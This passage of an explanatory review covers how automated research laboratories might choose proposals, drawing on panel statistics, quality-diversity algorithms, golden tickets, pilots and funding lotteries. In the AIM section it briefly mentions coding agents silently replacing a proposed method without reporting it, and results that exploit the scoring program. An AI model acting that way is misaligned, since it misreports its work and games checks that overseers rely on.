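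The better rule depends on the type of error. Averaging cancels random error, while letting any judge admit a proposal avoids a penalty that only some judges apply. A system can do both by having each judge score a proposal several times, averaging each judge's scores, and admitting the proposal if any of these averages passes. With four scores from each of four judges, an average proposal would get through 9% of the time instead of 50%. This takes sixteen calls per proposal, and the averaging reduces only errors that change from one reading to the next.

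### How many judges a panel is worth

The calculations so far assume that judges err independently. Correlated errors make a panel less useful. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors have correlation $r$, the error in the average of $n$ judges has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(1+(n-1)r\big).$$

This is the variance that a smaller number of independent judges would give, the effective number of judges:

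$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

A correlation of $r = 0.49$ has been found among the raw scores of model judges. At that correlation, five judges would be worth only $5/2.96$, or about 1.7 independent judges, and even an unlimited number would be worth only $1/r$, or about two.

But using the correlation between raw scores as $r$ makes a panel look worse than it is, since judges also agree when they both recognise real merit. If two judges' errors are independent and vary as much as the proposals' true promise, their scores have a correlation of 0.5. The formula would then count five such judges as 1.7, when they should count as five. Raw scores therefore give only a rough guide, because calculating $r$ accurately requires knowing how the projects turned out and subtracting their true promise from the scores.

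Shared errors also make the rule that any one judge may admit a proposal less effective. In the ten-niche example, suppose all four judges make the same decision about the penalty for 49% of niches and decide independently for the rest. Any two judges' penalties then have a correlation of 0.49, and expected coverage falls from 7.8 to 6.5. If the judges always made the same decision, expected coverage would be 5.1, as with one judge.

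Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes that journals and similar institutions make errors less alike in science done by AI agents by choosing reviewers from different operators (the people or organisations that run the agents) and, where possible, different model families. Reviewers would record their assessments before seeing anyone else's, and the institution would record which model wrote each one so that it could look for shared errors later. He argues that agents that seem independent may share an underlying model or training data, which would make their agreement weak evidence.

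Törnberg presents this as a hypothesis to test. He suggests comparing matched populations of agents under different rules, such as independent assessments in one and discussion among reviewers in the other. He runs MoltJournal, a journal for research agents that uses several of his principles, and declares this as a competing interest. The proposal doesn't specify how to combine the reviews. If the journal averaged them and applied one threshold, a niche that half the reviewers underrated would still be at a disadvantage.

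### Several criteria in each niche

A single overall score can also hurt unusual proposals by penalising uneven ones. Krieger and Nanda (2021) studied an internal start-up programme at a large pharmaceutical company, where evaluators scored ideas on five attributes and then divided hypothetical money among the ideas. The evaluators gave less to ideas with a mix of high and low scores than to ideas with more even scores. As a result, ideas that seemed risky but potentially very rewarding tended to lose to safer ones.

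Multi-objective MAP-Elites does not use an overall score. In *Multi-Objective Quality Diversity Optimization*, Pierrot, Richard and colleagues (2022) let each cell hold a Pareto front, a set of solutions none of which is better than another on every objective. Like MAP-Elites, the algorithm picks occupied cells at random and makes modified copies of their solutions, but it draws each parent at random from its cell's front, and some copies combine two parents. It differs from MAP-Elites mainly in how it updates a cell. It discards a new solution if one already in the cell is better on every objective. Otherwise, it adds the new solution and removes any that are worse than it on every objective.

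*Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties* (2026) gives a chemistry example in which a cell keeps both a molecule with an excellent optical property but poor energy and one with a moderate optical property but excellent energy.

The rule works in the same way for research proposals. Suppose four proposals fall in one niche.

| Proposal | Novelty | Feasibility | Significance | Average | On the Pareto front | Chance of selection by lexicase |
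|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 9 | 3 | 7 | 6.3 | Yes | 1/2 |
| K | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | Yes | 1/6 |
| L | 4 | 9 | 6 | 6.3 | Yes | 1/3 |
| M | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.3 | No | 0 |

Ordinary MAP-Elites, using the average, would keep only K. The multi-objective version keeps J, K and L and removes only M, which K beats on every score. J would stay however low its feasibility score was, because nothing in the niche beats it on novelty.

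The objectives can also be the scores of different judges. In an earlier example, a conventional proof about training data beat an unusual one by 6 to 5, because the judge took 3 points off the unusual proof's true promise of 8. If a second judge gives the conventional proof a 6 and the unusual one an 8, neither proof beats the other on both scores, so the cell keeps them both.

Pierrot and colleagues compare archives by hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area between the front and a fixed reference point. With novelty and feasibility as the objectives and the reference point at zero, K alone covers 49, while J, K and L together cover 63. On an optimisation benchmark and simulated robot control tasks, their algorithm found diverse solutions and did about as well overall as standard multi-objective algorithms. In several cases, the best trade-offs came from different cells. The scores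 came from formulas and simulators, as in most earlier experiments with archives.

The drawback is that Pareto fronts get crowded as objectives are added. If ten proposals in a cell had independent scores, an average of 2.9 would be on the front with two objectives and 6.9 with four. The filter then removes few proposals, and a judge that scored at random would keep as many on the front as a good one. Pierrot and colleagues limit the size of each front and replace solutions at random once it is full. *Multi-Objective Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2025) describes a later version that first drops the solution whose scores are most like its neighbours'. Other multi-objective archives, such as MCX and MOVE, keep only one solution per cell, according to *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* (2024), and so lose most of the trade-offs.

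### Lexicase selection

Lexicase selection also keeps the criteria separate, but it chooses one candidate at a time. It comes from genetic programming, in which an evolutionary algorithm writes computer programs and tests them on a set of training cases. To choose each parent for the next generation, the algorithm shuffles the cases and starts with the whole population. It keeps only the programs with the lowest error on the first case, then only the best of those on the second, and continues until one program is left. If several remain after the last case, it picks one at random.

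For the four proposals in the table, the criteria take the place of the training cases. If novelty comes first, J wins immediately, and if feasibility comes first, L does. If significance comes first, J and K tie, and the next criterion decides between them. Across all six orders, J wins three times and L twice. K wins only once, although it has the best average.

With finely graded scores, ties are rare, so the first criterion almost always decides the winner. A variant called epsilon lexicase therefore keeps every candidate that scores within a set distance of the best on each criterion. With a distance of 2 points, K would win under every order, because it is never more than 2 points behind and each of the others is weak on at least one criterion. A large tolerance can bring back the preference for balanced proposals that the method was supposed to avoid.

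In *Lexicase Selection of Specialists*, Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2019) tested whether lexicase selection depends on specialists, programs that do very well on some cases but have high total error. They had been struck by an earlier run that produced 45 solutions at once, all from the same parent. That parent and its own parent were each in the worst quarter of their generation by total error.

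To test the idea, they placed a filter before the selection step. It ranked a population of 1,000 programs by total error and let only the best become parents, with the cutoff varied from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. On all eight programming problems, lexicase selection found significantly fewer solutions as the filter became stricter. The filter had no significant effect on any of them under tournament selection, which draws seven programs at random and takes the one with the lowest total error. Tournament selection rarely chose specialists even without the filter. The variety of behaviour in the lexicase populations also fell on seven of the eight problems and rose on the eighth.

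This filter resembles a global threshold on an average score, and the experiment is unusual because it changes only the filter. It supports the concern that such a threshold can undo the effect of a selection rule that favours variety. The experiment differs from filtering research proposals in two important ways. First, the error on a training case is a measurement, whereas a novelty score is an opinion, and lexicase selection would give an erratic judge full control whenever its criterion came first. Second, a program counts as a solution only if it passes every test, so the specialists were useful only as ancestors of solutions.

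### Golden tickets

Some research funders already let a single reviewer admit a proposal. Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, describes the "golden ticket" or wildcard, which a reviewer can use once per funding call to fund a proposal that the rest of the panel might reject. Because of this limit, four golden tickets can add at most four projects, however large the pool is. If any judge could admit any number of proposals, four judges with noisy scores would let through half of the proposals of average quality.

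The Danish Villum Foundation uses golden tickets in Villum Experiment, a programme for unorthodox research. Under the rules in *Villum Experiment selection process* (Villum Foundation, 2025), three members of a 21-person international panel independently rate each anonymous application for originality, impact and appropriateness, and the panel never meets. Each reviewer has one golden ticket, a decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund every application that receives one. The review form (Villum Foundation, 2022) reserves this vote for a "truly extraordinary" application and requires a written reason.

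Feliciani distinguishes between using the ticket before and after hearing other reviewers' opinions. Using it before makes a reviewer less open to influence, but may waste the ticket on a proposal that would have won anyway. Waiting for the panel's discussion can avoid this, but the reviewer may lose confidence in a risky proposal after hearing that everyone else dislikes it. An automated system could avoid both problems by having each model judge privately rank its top proposals, then giving that judge's ticket to the highest-ranked one that the panel's ordinary rule had rejected.

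Little is known about whether golden tickets lead to better research. The Volkswagen Foundation also uses them, and the US National Science Foundation has been working towards it. But so few projects are funded through tickets that Feliciani expects gathering enough cases for a quantitative evaluation to take many years. Villum Experiment made its first awards in 2017. CFA's *A study of the influence of blind peer review* announces research on the programme by a centre at Aarhus University. Because the programme combines golden tickets with anonymous applications and independent reviews, it would be hard to tell which feature had produced any effect. An automated laboratory could learn faster, because it could issue hundreds of tickets and compare the projects they funded with others that had similar average scores.

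### Whether disagreement predicts impact

Golden tickets make the most sense if a proposal that divides reviewers is more promising than its average score suggests. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* tested this with 227 funded applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences from 1999 to 2006. It measured disagreement by the standard deviation and the range of the reviewers' scores, and impact by citations, adjusted for field and year. Applications with better average scores led to clearly more citations. Neither measure of disagreement was associated with citations.

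This is limited evidence against treating disagreement as a bonus in its own right. All 227 applications were funded, so the study has a selective labels problem. It has no results for divisive proposals that were rejected because their average score was too low, which are the ones a golden ticket is meant to rescue. The study also tested for a higher average return, which matters less to a laboratory that needs only one large success.

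Hill argues in *Disagreements in peer review* that differences between reviewers are to be expected and don't show that peer review is flawed. Reviewers may disagree because one knows of an obstacle that another has missed, because they value different kinds of results, or because one read the proposal carelessly. A golden ticket is useful in the first two cases but not in the last, and the spread of the scores doesn't show which case applies.

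Choosing reviewers who seem different doesn't guarantee very different judgments. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to see whether agreement depended on factors such as the reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise. Reviewers of the same gender disagreed less, for example, but most of the effects were small. A laboratory that chooses model judges by developer or persona would likewise need to compare the judges' errors before counting them as separate opinions.

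## The view that judgement should wait for results

A bigger panel gives a system more opinions about the same written proposal, but no new evidence. Advocates of delayed evaluation would rather spend the effort on gathering evidence. They argue that an early score mostly measures how a proposal reads, and that an unfamiliar proposal needs development before its merit shows. A familiar one can be developed with code, settings and test data that researchers have refined for years.

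### Scores before and after the work

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, 43 researchers carried out ideas that experts had already scored as written proposals. Human researchers had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. All were new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as social bias, coding and factual accuracy. Each participant named preferred topics, was randomly assigned an idea on one of them and spent an average of 103 hours turning it into a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers and code.

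| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores fell significantly more for the model-written ideas than for the human ones on all four measures. The model-written ideas started significantly ahead and finished behind on every measure, though the final differences were not statistically significant when each project was treated as one data point. Early and late scores were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for the model-written ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative.

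The reviewers' comments help to explain the drop. Those who read only the proposals often assumed that the method would work, whereas those who read the finished papers could see whether it had. The later reviewers also noticed missing baselines, high computing costs and results that might not generalise, which the earlier ones had almost entirely overlooked. The participants also replaced the human evaluations planned in six of the model-written ideas with automatic scoring to save time and money, but excluding those six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

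This is good evidence that early scores can mislead, at least for ideas about prompting, but it does not show that unfamiliar ideas improve with development. Scores fell the most for the ideas that had looked more novel, so waiting would have corrected an overestimate here rather than helped research that the judge had underrated.

Some of the weak correlation is probably noise, since people don't score even an unchanged idea consistently. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate the same human-written idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of their overall ratings was 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement. One person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 before the change clearly exceeded the noise. Zhang and colleagues also tuned a model judge to the first round of ratings and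 let it choose ideas for the second. Its choices seemed better, but the gain vanished after they corrected for the shift in the researchers' own standards. A delay is therefore of little use unless someone works on the proposal in the meantime.

### Protecting a new design while it develops

The best evidence that good designs can start badly comes from simulated robots. Cheney, Bongard and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines*, evolved soft robots made of small cubes (voxels), some of which acted as muscles, and scored each robot by the distance it travelled. Suppose a walking robot gets longer legs, which would let it take longer strides. Its controller still pushes with the force that suited the old legs, so the robot stumbles, and an ordinary evolutionary algorithm removes it.

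Their remedy gives each robot a "morphological age" $a$, the number of generations since its body last changed. A change to the controller leaves the clock running, and a change to the body sets it back to zero. If $f$ is the distance travelled, robot $j$ can displace robot $i$ only if

$$f_j > f_i \quad\text{and}\quad a_j \le a_i.$$

Suppose a parent travels 20 voxels at age 30, and its child, with a new body, travels 15. The parent can't displace the child, because the parent has had longer to adapt. If the child reaches 21 voxels twelve generations later while the parent is still at 20, the child displaces the parent. Cheney and colleagues call this an overtake.

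Each method ran 30 times for 5,000 generations. With protection, the best robots travelled 32.0 voxels on average, compared with 21.7 without it. There were 76.7 overtakes per run with protection and 1.4 without. The unprotected runs made no significant progress after generation 1,000.

A control experiment makes the result more convincing. Protecting new bodies also keeps the population more diverse, which might have helped by itself. To test this, the researchers protected new controllers instead, while the bodies adapted to them. Those robots travelled only 22.0 voxels, not significantly farther than robots with no protection. In research, a new method would correspond to a new body, and its code and settings to the controller. The experiment suggests protecting a new method while its code and settings are adapted to it.

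Protecting new designs from older competitors requires a rule for what counts as new. In robots with up to 1,000 voxels, a trivial change to the body could renew protection, so the researchers also tried renewing it only when more than 20% of the voxels changed. In a harder version of the task, with neural network controllers, robots travelled 31.3 voxels under the 20% rule, 17.2 when any change to the body renewed protection, and 13.9 without protection. A research agent that could renew its protection by rewording its proposal would never have to face older competitors.

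Protection didn't produce lasting variety, however. Of the 30 high-resolution runs with the 20% rule, the ten best all ended with the same body, although they had started from different ones. Cheney and colleagues wanted the best design and counted this as a success. A laboratory that wants several kinds of project would need niches as well as protection.

An older method protects every newcomer, whatever part of it is new. Hornby (2006), in *ALPS*, counts how long a design's genetic material has been evolving. A random design starts at age 0, and a child is one generation older than its oldest parent, so a lineage can't become young again by changing. The algorithm sorts the population into layers with rising age limits, for example 20, 40, 80 and 180 generations, and follows three rules:

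1. Designs breed only with others in their own layer or the one below.
2. A design that gets too old for its layer moves up, but only if it can beat at least one design there, in which case it replaces the worst.
3. At regular intervals, the algorithm refills the youngest layer with random designs.

Hornby tested it on an antenna problem similar to one from a NASA mission, where it significantly outperformed four other evolutionary algorithms. One of these also used layers and added random new designs, but sorted designs by fitness instead of age. There, a fully developed but mediocre design can stay near the top of a layer and block newer ones. The fitness-sorted algorithm did worse than restarting an ordinary search many times.

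*Guarding against premature convergence while accelerating evolutionary search* (2010) reports that continuous exploration of this kind greatly increases search time. To shorten the search, the paper combines age layers with early stopping, which again means deciding on incomplete evidence.

### How timing changes the risks people take

The timing of a judgement can also affect which proposals people write. Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research while ex ante review*, discourages it, compare review of finished work with review of proposals. In their model, each scientist assigns probabilities to competing claims and updates them by Bayes' rule when a result comes in. Everyone agrees on how likely each result would be if a given claim were true. A result is worth as much as it shifts beliefs, so the expected value of an experiment is

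$$\sum_y P(y)\,v(y),$$

where $P(y)$ is the probability of result $y$ and $v(y)$ the value of the resulting shift.

A researcher who expects journals to judge the finished work chooses a project using her own probabilities for the possible results, because the reviewers will know the result by the time they read the paper. But if she needs a grant, she has to satisfy reviewers who judge the project using their own probabilities.

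A simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose an experiment will settle whether a claim is true. The researcher gives the claim probability $p$ and everyone else gives it $r$. Gross and Bergstrom measure error in their numerical example by the squared distance from the truth, so her peers learn $(1-r)^2$ if the claim is true and $r^2$ if it is false. She expects the experiment to be worth

$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2,$$

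while proposal reviewers expect

$$r(1-r)^2+(1-r)r^2=r(1-r).$$

For a bold project with $p=0.9$ and $r=0.1$, the researcher's figure is 0.73 and the reviewers' is 0.09. For a safe project on which everyone is undecided, both figures are 0.25. She would choose the bold project if reviewers judged results and the safe one if they judged proposals.

When her experiment is less decisive, even a researcher who wants to surprise her peers avoids questions they consider nearly settled, because they would dismiss a surprising result as a fluke.

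Reviewers' instructions matter too. Gross and Bergstrom imagine a definitive test for life on Mars in a field where 70% of scientists are sure there is none and 30% are sure there is. A reviewer who considers only what he would learn himself values the test at 0, since he expects it to confirm what he already believes. If reviewers consider what the whole field would learn, their average valuation is

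$$0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=0.42.$$

A single model judge's score can't reflect such disagreements among experts unless the judge has information about them from another source.

Some evidence from research funding fits the model. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, gave reviewers mock assessments that varied in the risks and weaknesses described. A proposal's risks predicted the reviewers' scores more strongly than its strengths did. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* compares five project grants with three Dutch Spinoza prizes. Grant applicants expected conservative panels, so they added risky elements only where failure wouldn't endanger the project. Gross and Bergstrom also cite a survey of scientists who had received rapid grants for COVID-19 research. 78% said that with steady, unconstrained funding they would change direction "a lot", and 44% said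 they would pursue hypotheses that others consider unlikely.

None of this proves that more risk would be better, and Gross and Bergstrom don't claim that it would. The bold project is worth 0.73 only if the researcher's confidence is justified. If her peers are right to give the claim a probability of 0.1, the project's expected value is 0.09, as the proposal reviewers thought.

*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* analyses a problem with rewarding results. Others can't reliably observe how hard a scientist worked or how risky the project was, so they may not know whether a failure came from bad luck or too little effort. Rewards that encourage hard work therefore discourage risk. But an automated laboratory can record its agents' code and computing time, so it needn't penalise a well-executed failure.

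AI agents might not respond to the timing of review, depending on how the laboratory trains and selects them. They would respond only if their expectations differ from the judge's and they gain when they turn out to be right. If the agents and the judge are copies of one model, their expectations may differ little.

### Searching with executed experiments

Several automated research systems in use in 2026 already score executed work. Heuresis, for example, takes its quality scores from executed runs. *AIM* divides such systems into two types. In a solution-driven search, such as AdaEvolve, a model repeatedly changes a program, runs it and uses the score to decide what to change next. In an idea-driven search, such as ScientistOne, the system keeps a set of written ideas, chooses which to pursue and has a coding agent implement those.

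In each round of the paper's own idea-driven system, a language model groups all the ideas into clusters, then ranks the clusters and the untested ideas by how promising they look given the results so far. It picks some leading ideas and deliberately includes some low-ranked or neglected ones. The rest stay in the pool and get a new rank in the next round. The early judgement determines the order of testing, and an idea goes untested only if the budget runs out before its turn.

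One example from the paper shows why the low-ranked picks matter. In a task on choosing training data, the system tested two ideas from its top cluster, which it had ranked first and fifth of six. The first scored 0.119, and the fifth scored 0.377, which equalled the best result so far. However, the system put another cluster last after testing only two of its nine ideas, so a whole direction can still be ranked last on very little evidence.

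The researchers compared ten search configurations, including their own, on five tasks that involved making code faster. All of them used the same language model, with at most 300 executions and six hours per run. Among the idea-driven methods, AIM averaged 67.0 and ScientistOne 65.4, but the others scored between 56.8 and 61.9. The solution-driven methods scored between 54.7 and 63.3, with AdaEvolve the highest. Keeping explicit ideas was evidently not enough to give an advantage.

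On five longer tasks, AIM averaged 55.8 and ScientistOne 50.9. On the four that the solution-driven methods could handle, AIM averaged 54.4 and AdaEvolve 44.8, although AdaEvolve won the data-selection task by 82.7 to 61.8. The researchers suspect that patiently tuning one recipe works better on that task than trying different approaches.

They also analyse when it pays to try many directions. Suppose there are $K$ directions, $G$ of them are good, and nothing distinguishes the good ones in advance. Trying $C$ directions finds at least one good one with probability

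$$1-\binom{K-G}{C}\Big/\binom{K}{C}.$$

With five good directions among 100, ten tests find at least one of them 42% of the time, and twenty tests do so 68% of the time. If half the directions were good, a few tests would almost certainly be enough, and the laboratory could spend the rest of its budget on refinement.

The idea-driven systems explored more widely when the task was to speed up the attention computation in language models. That task has many possible approaches. The difference was much smaller on a sorting task in which the algorithm is largely fixed. The measure of exploration was rough because it reduced each program to a point on a two-dimensional map and took the area the points covered.

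Judging by results also requires checking that the experiment tested the proposed idea. A coding agent may replace an unfamiliar method with one it knows better without reporting it, and the results would then count for or against the wrong proposal. AIM's auditor compares the code with the idea, rewrites the idea's description if they don't match, and discards results that exploit the scoring program. On the attention task, removing the auditor lowered the final score from 90.5 to 87.6.

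### What pilots cost

Carrying out a project costs far more than reading about it. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, each review cost $50, while labour for an average project of 103 hours cost about $2,660. A short pilot is a compromise between the two.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 proposals and 200 units of computing, and a full test takes 10 units. If it selects proposals by scoring the written versions, it can run 20 full tests. If it first runs a one-unit pilot of every proposal, 100 units are left, enough for 10 full tests. If each pilot is the first tenth of a full test, finishing one takes only 9 more units, so the laboratory can finish 11.

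The pilots have to be informative enough to make up for the lost tests. Suppose that promise and scores are normally distributed and that the written scores have a correlation of 0.35 with true promise. A proposal whose true promise is 2.33 standard deviations above average, which puts it in the top 1%, then has a 49% chance of being among the 20 that the laboratory tests. If the laboratory tested only 10, the pilot results would need a correlation of 0.54 with true promise to give the proposal the same chance. With a correlation of 0.7, its chance would be 69%.

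In the ten-niche model, half the niches are again unfamiliar, all ten are equally good, and the only error in the written scores is a penalty on proposals from the unfamiliar half. The table gives coverage, measured as the expected number of niches that get at least one full test.

| Plan | Full tests | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose by written score | 20 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| Pilot all 100, no penalty in the pilots | 10 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
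| Pilot the 40 with the best written scores, no penalty in the pilots | 16 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| Pilot all 100, same penalty in the pilots | 10 | 5.4 | 4.6 |

With a penalty of 1, piloting every proposal lowers coverage even though the pilots are unbiased, because the laboratory can run only half as many full tests. It raises coverage only when the written scores are more biased. The best plan in both columns drops the 60 proposals with the lowest written scores and uses pilots to choose among the other 40. Most of the good unfamiliar proposals pass this lenient first cut, and the laboratory can still run 16 full tests.

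### When the benchmark becomes the shared judge

The last row of the table shows the main objection to delayed evaluation. If the pilot has the same bias as the written score, the laboratory pays for 100 pilots and gets lower coverage. This could easily happen if a language model with a typicality bias reads the pilot's report and scores it.

A measured result is harder to dispute, but one benchmark can impose a single preference on every agent just as a model judge can. *AIM* gives each task one fixed scoring program, which is reasonable when the goal is to make a given piece of code faster. But if a laboratory scored every pilot by accuracy on one test set, a project that proved a theoretical bound or made a model easier to understand would score nothing, even if it succeeded. Each niche may need its own measure of success. The laboratory would then need local competition to choose among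 projects, because their results wouldn't be on the same scale.

Even an accurate benchmark can be unfair to methods that start slowly. A familiar method might score 5 after one unit of work and 6 after ten, while an unfamiliar one scores 2 after one unit and 9 after ten. A one-unit pilot would measure both correctly, but choosing by its results would eliminate the method that does better after ten units. Age layers wouldn't help, because the two projects are the same age. If familiar methods generally start with better code and settings, short pilots will also be biased toward typical proposals.

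AIM acknowledges that some directions, such as machine learning systems that depend on careful tuning, need substantial refinement before anyone can assess them. Cheney and colleagues considered protecting each new body for a fixed number of generations, but decided that the right number would depend on the robot, the task and the stage of the search. Longer pilots would reduce the problem, but in the 200-unit example, two-unit pilots of all 100 proposals would use the entire budget. The laboratory would therefore have to pilot only some proposals, chosen by written score or by lottery.

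## The view that a low bar and a lottery should replace ranking

If a laboratory can't pilot every proposal, it has to choose which ones to try. Those most sceptical of scoring would draw lots among all the workable proposals, because they think a judge can recognise a proposal that won't work but can't tell which of the others will do best. Unlike a golden ticket, a lottery gives a chance to sound proposals that no judge likes.

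A judge with this weakness could look quite good in a validation study. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are unworkable, and their average true promise is 2 standard deviations below that of the other 80. The judge scores the unworkable proposals 3 points lower on average, but within each group its scores vary at random, with a standard deviation of 1. Across all 100 proposals, its scores correlate with true promise at 0.48. Among the 80 workable proposals the correlation is zero, so ranking them by score is no better than drawing lots.

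### Pass or fail, then novelty

Lehman and Stanley (2010), in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, proposed a search method of this kind, called minimal-criterion novelty search. All successful organisms meet the same minimal criteria, survival and reproduction, and evolution finds many different ways of meeting them. The algorithm imitates this in three steps:

1. Test each solution against a fixed criterion that it either passes or fails.
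2. Give every solution that fails a novelty score of zero, and calculate the novelty of the others as usual.
3. Choose parents by novelty alone, make modified copies of them, and start again.

Until something passes, all solutions score zero and the search is blind, so it may need a starting solution that already passes.

In the example with proposals A to F, a minimum score of 3 lets all six through, including F, D and E, which are the three most novel and have the three lowest scores. With a minimum of 6, only A, B and C pass, the same three that global selection keeps. A minimal criterion is therefore also a global threshold, but a very low one, and the score no longer counts once a proposal has passed.

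In the ten-niche model, a low threshold followed by a lottery covers more niches but selects less promising projects. With the penalty on half the niches, the original threshold of 1 left 5.1 niches and an average true promise of 1.63. With a threshold of −1, about 67 of the 100 proposals pass, and every niche almost certainly keeps at least one. Choosing nine of those 67 by lottery for experiments covers 6.2 niches on average, but the average true promise of the tested projects falls to 0.48. The loss is so large because the judge in this model ranks perfectly within each niche.

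In the simulations that use minimal criteria, a program can check whether a solution passes. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) describes a simulated world called Chromaria, where a creature reproduces if it plants itself somewhere with colours similar to its own. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017), mazes evolve together with the agents that have to cross them. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes, without an archive or descriptors.

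A research proposal can't be tested this way until someone writes the code or attempts the proof. Reviewers in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* missed problems, which suggests that reading a proposal may not be enough to tell whether it is workable.

### A penalty for novelty among grant reviewers

The evidence that judges can't rank sound proposals comes mostly from human grant review. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) worked with an American medical school on a real competition for research ideas about endocrine-related disease. The competition drew 150 proposals of about six pages each. The researchers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 evaluators from the school, who scored them from 1 to 10 for impact. Evaluators and applicants didn't know each other's names.

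The researchers measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs.

Boudreau and colleagues found that a proposal at the top of the novelty scale scored 2.67 points lower than an otherwise similar one at the bottom, where the average score for all proposals was 5.7. Most of this penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals, and at low levels of novelty a small increase raised the score. A proposal at the top of the scale that would otherwise have scored 7 would get 4.3, which fails a threshold of 6 but passes one of 4. They add that averaging more opinions can't remove such a penalty.

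The study assigned readers to proposals at random but didn't randomise how novel the proposals were, so this part of it wasn't a randomised experiment. The novelty estimate comes from 689 scores of proposals from within the university, where the researchers could control for topic, length and the author's publication record. They couldn't rule out that very novel projects really are worse on average, because the study has no data on how the projects turned out.

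Evaluators' expertise also affected the ranking. They scored the proposals closest to their own field about a point lower than those furthest from it. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the proposals using only the closest experts' scores, the average proposal moved 32 places from its rank based on all evaluators' scores. In two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals, a proposal's position would differ by about 50 places on average.

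### How well panel scores predict output

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, examined 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the publications from each grant within five years and the citations to those publications up to 2013.

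The scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. In pairs of one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant had the better score only about 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect percentile score of zero, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could simply identify the best 20% of applications, and the agency could fund some of those at random. *Research Funding* (2016), which argues for a similar lottery, cites two smaller NIH studies that also found little predictive power.

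A cut at 20%, though, removes four out of five applications before the draw, which is not a low bar. In the ten-niche model, unfamiliar proposals make up half of the pool, but after such a cut they would make up only 18% of the proposals in the lottery.

An earlier analysis of the NIH data, covering more than 130,000 grants with a wider range of scores, found that scores did predict outcomes, even after allowing for applicants' track records. Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025) report in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* that, in this earlier analysis, a score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-up patents. They suggest that both analyses could be right, because panels may recognise the top 2% of applications and the weak ones but distinguish poorly between those in the 2% to 20% range,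 where the NIH's cutoff usually falls. Another possible explanation for the result in the top 2% is that established scientists get both better scores and more citations.

Among the 227 funded applications in the study of reviewer disagreement, scores and citations were also linked. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (2014), which used the same applications, reports that citations varied widely among applications with similar scores.

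The 1% figure makes the scores look less useful than they are, partly because it leaves out the applications that panels liked least. Lindner and colleagues explain in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015) that studies of funded grants alone can understate how well scores predict results. Fang and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of about 0.09 between scores and results within the top fifth of applications. If scores and results followed a normal distribution, that would correspond to about 0.19 across all applications, which is still weak.

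The other reason is that citations vary so much that even a weak predictor can raise the average noticeably. In Fang and colleagues' data, each one-point improvement in percentile score was associated with 9.6 more citations. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 20, the better half of the grants would average 96 more citations than the worse half. Choosing half of the grants by lottery, instead of taking the better half, would then lower the average by about 48 citations per grant. That is a lot when half of the grants had fewer than 128. Some of the difference may be spurious, because newer grants tended to have better scores and papers received more citations as time went on.

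### Lotteries run by research funders

Some funders hold a lottery only among the middling applications. Wellcome, a British charitable foundation, did this in a fund for improving research culture. According to *The Luck of the Draw* (2023), a committee sorted applications into gold, silver and bronze groups. Gold applications had top priority for funding and bronze ones had none. A computer script drew lots among the silver applications, which were fundable but had some risks or minor flaws.

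More often, a funder sets a quality threshold and gives every application that meets it the same chance of funding. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the British Academy, Science Foundation Ireland, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the funders that have done this. It also lists the European Research Council, but Gigerenzer and colleagues say the council had only explored the idea. The 2025 paper's objection is that this method can fund a proposal clearly weaker than one it rejects. With a threshold of 6, a proposal that every reviewer scores 9 has no better chance than one they all score 6.

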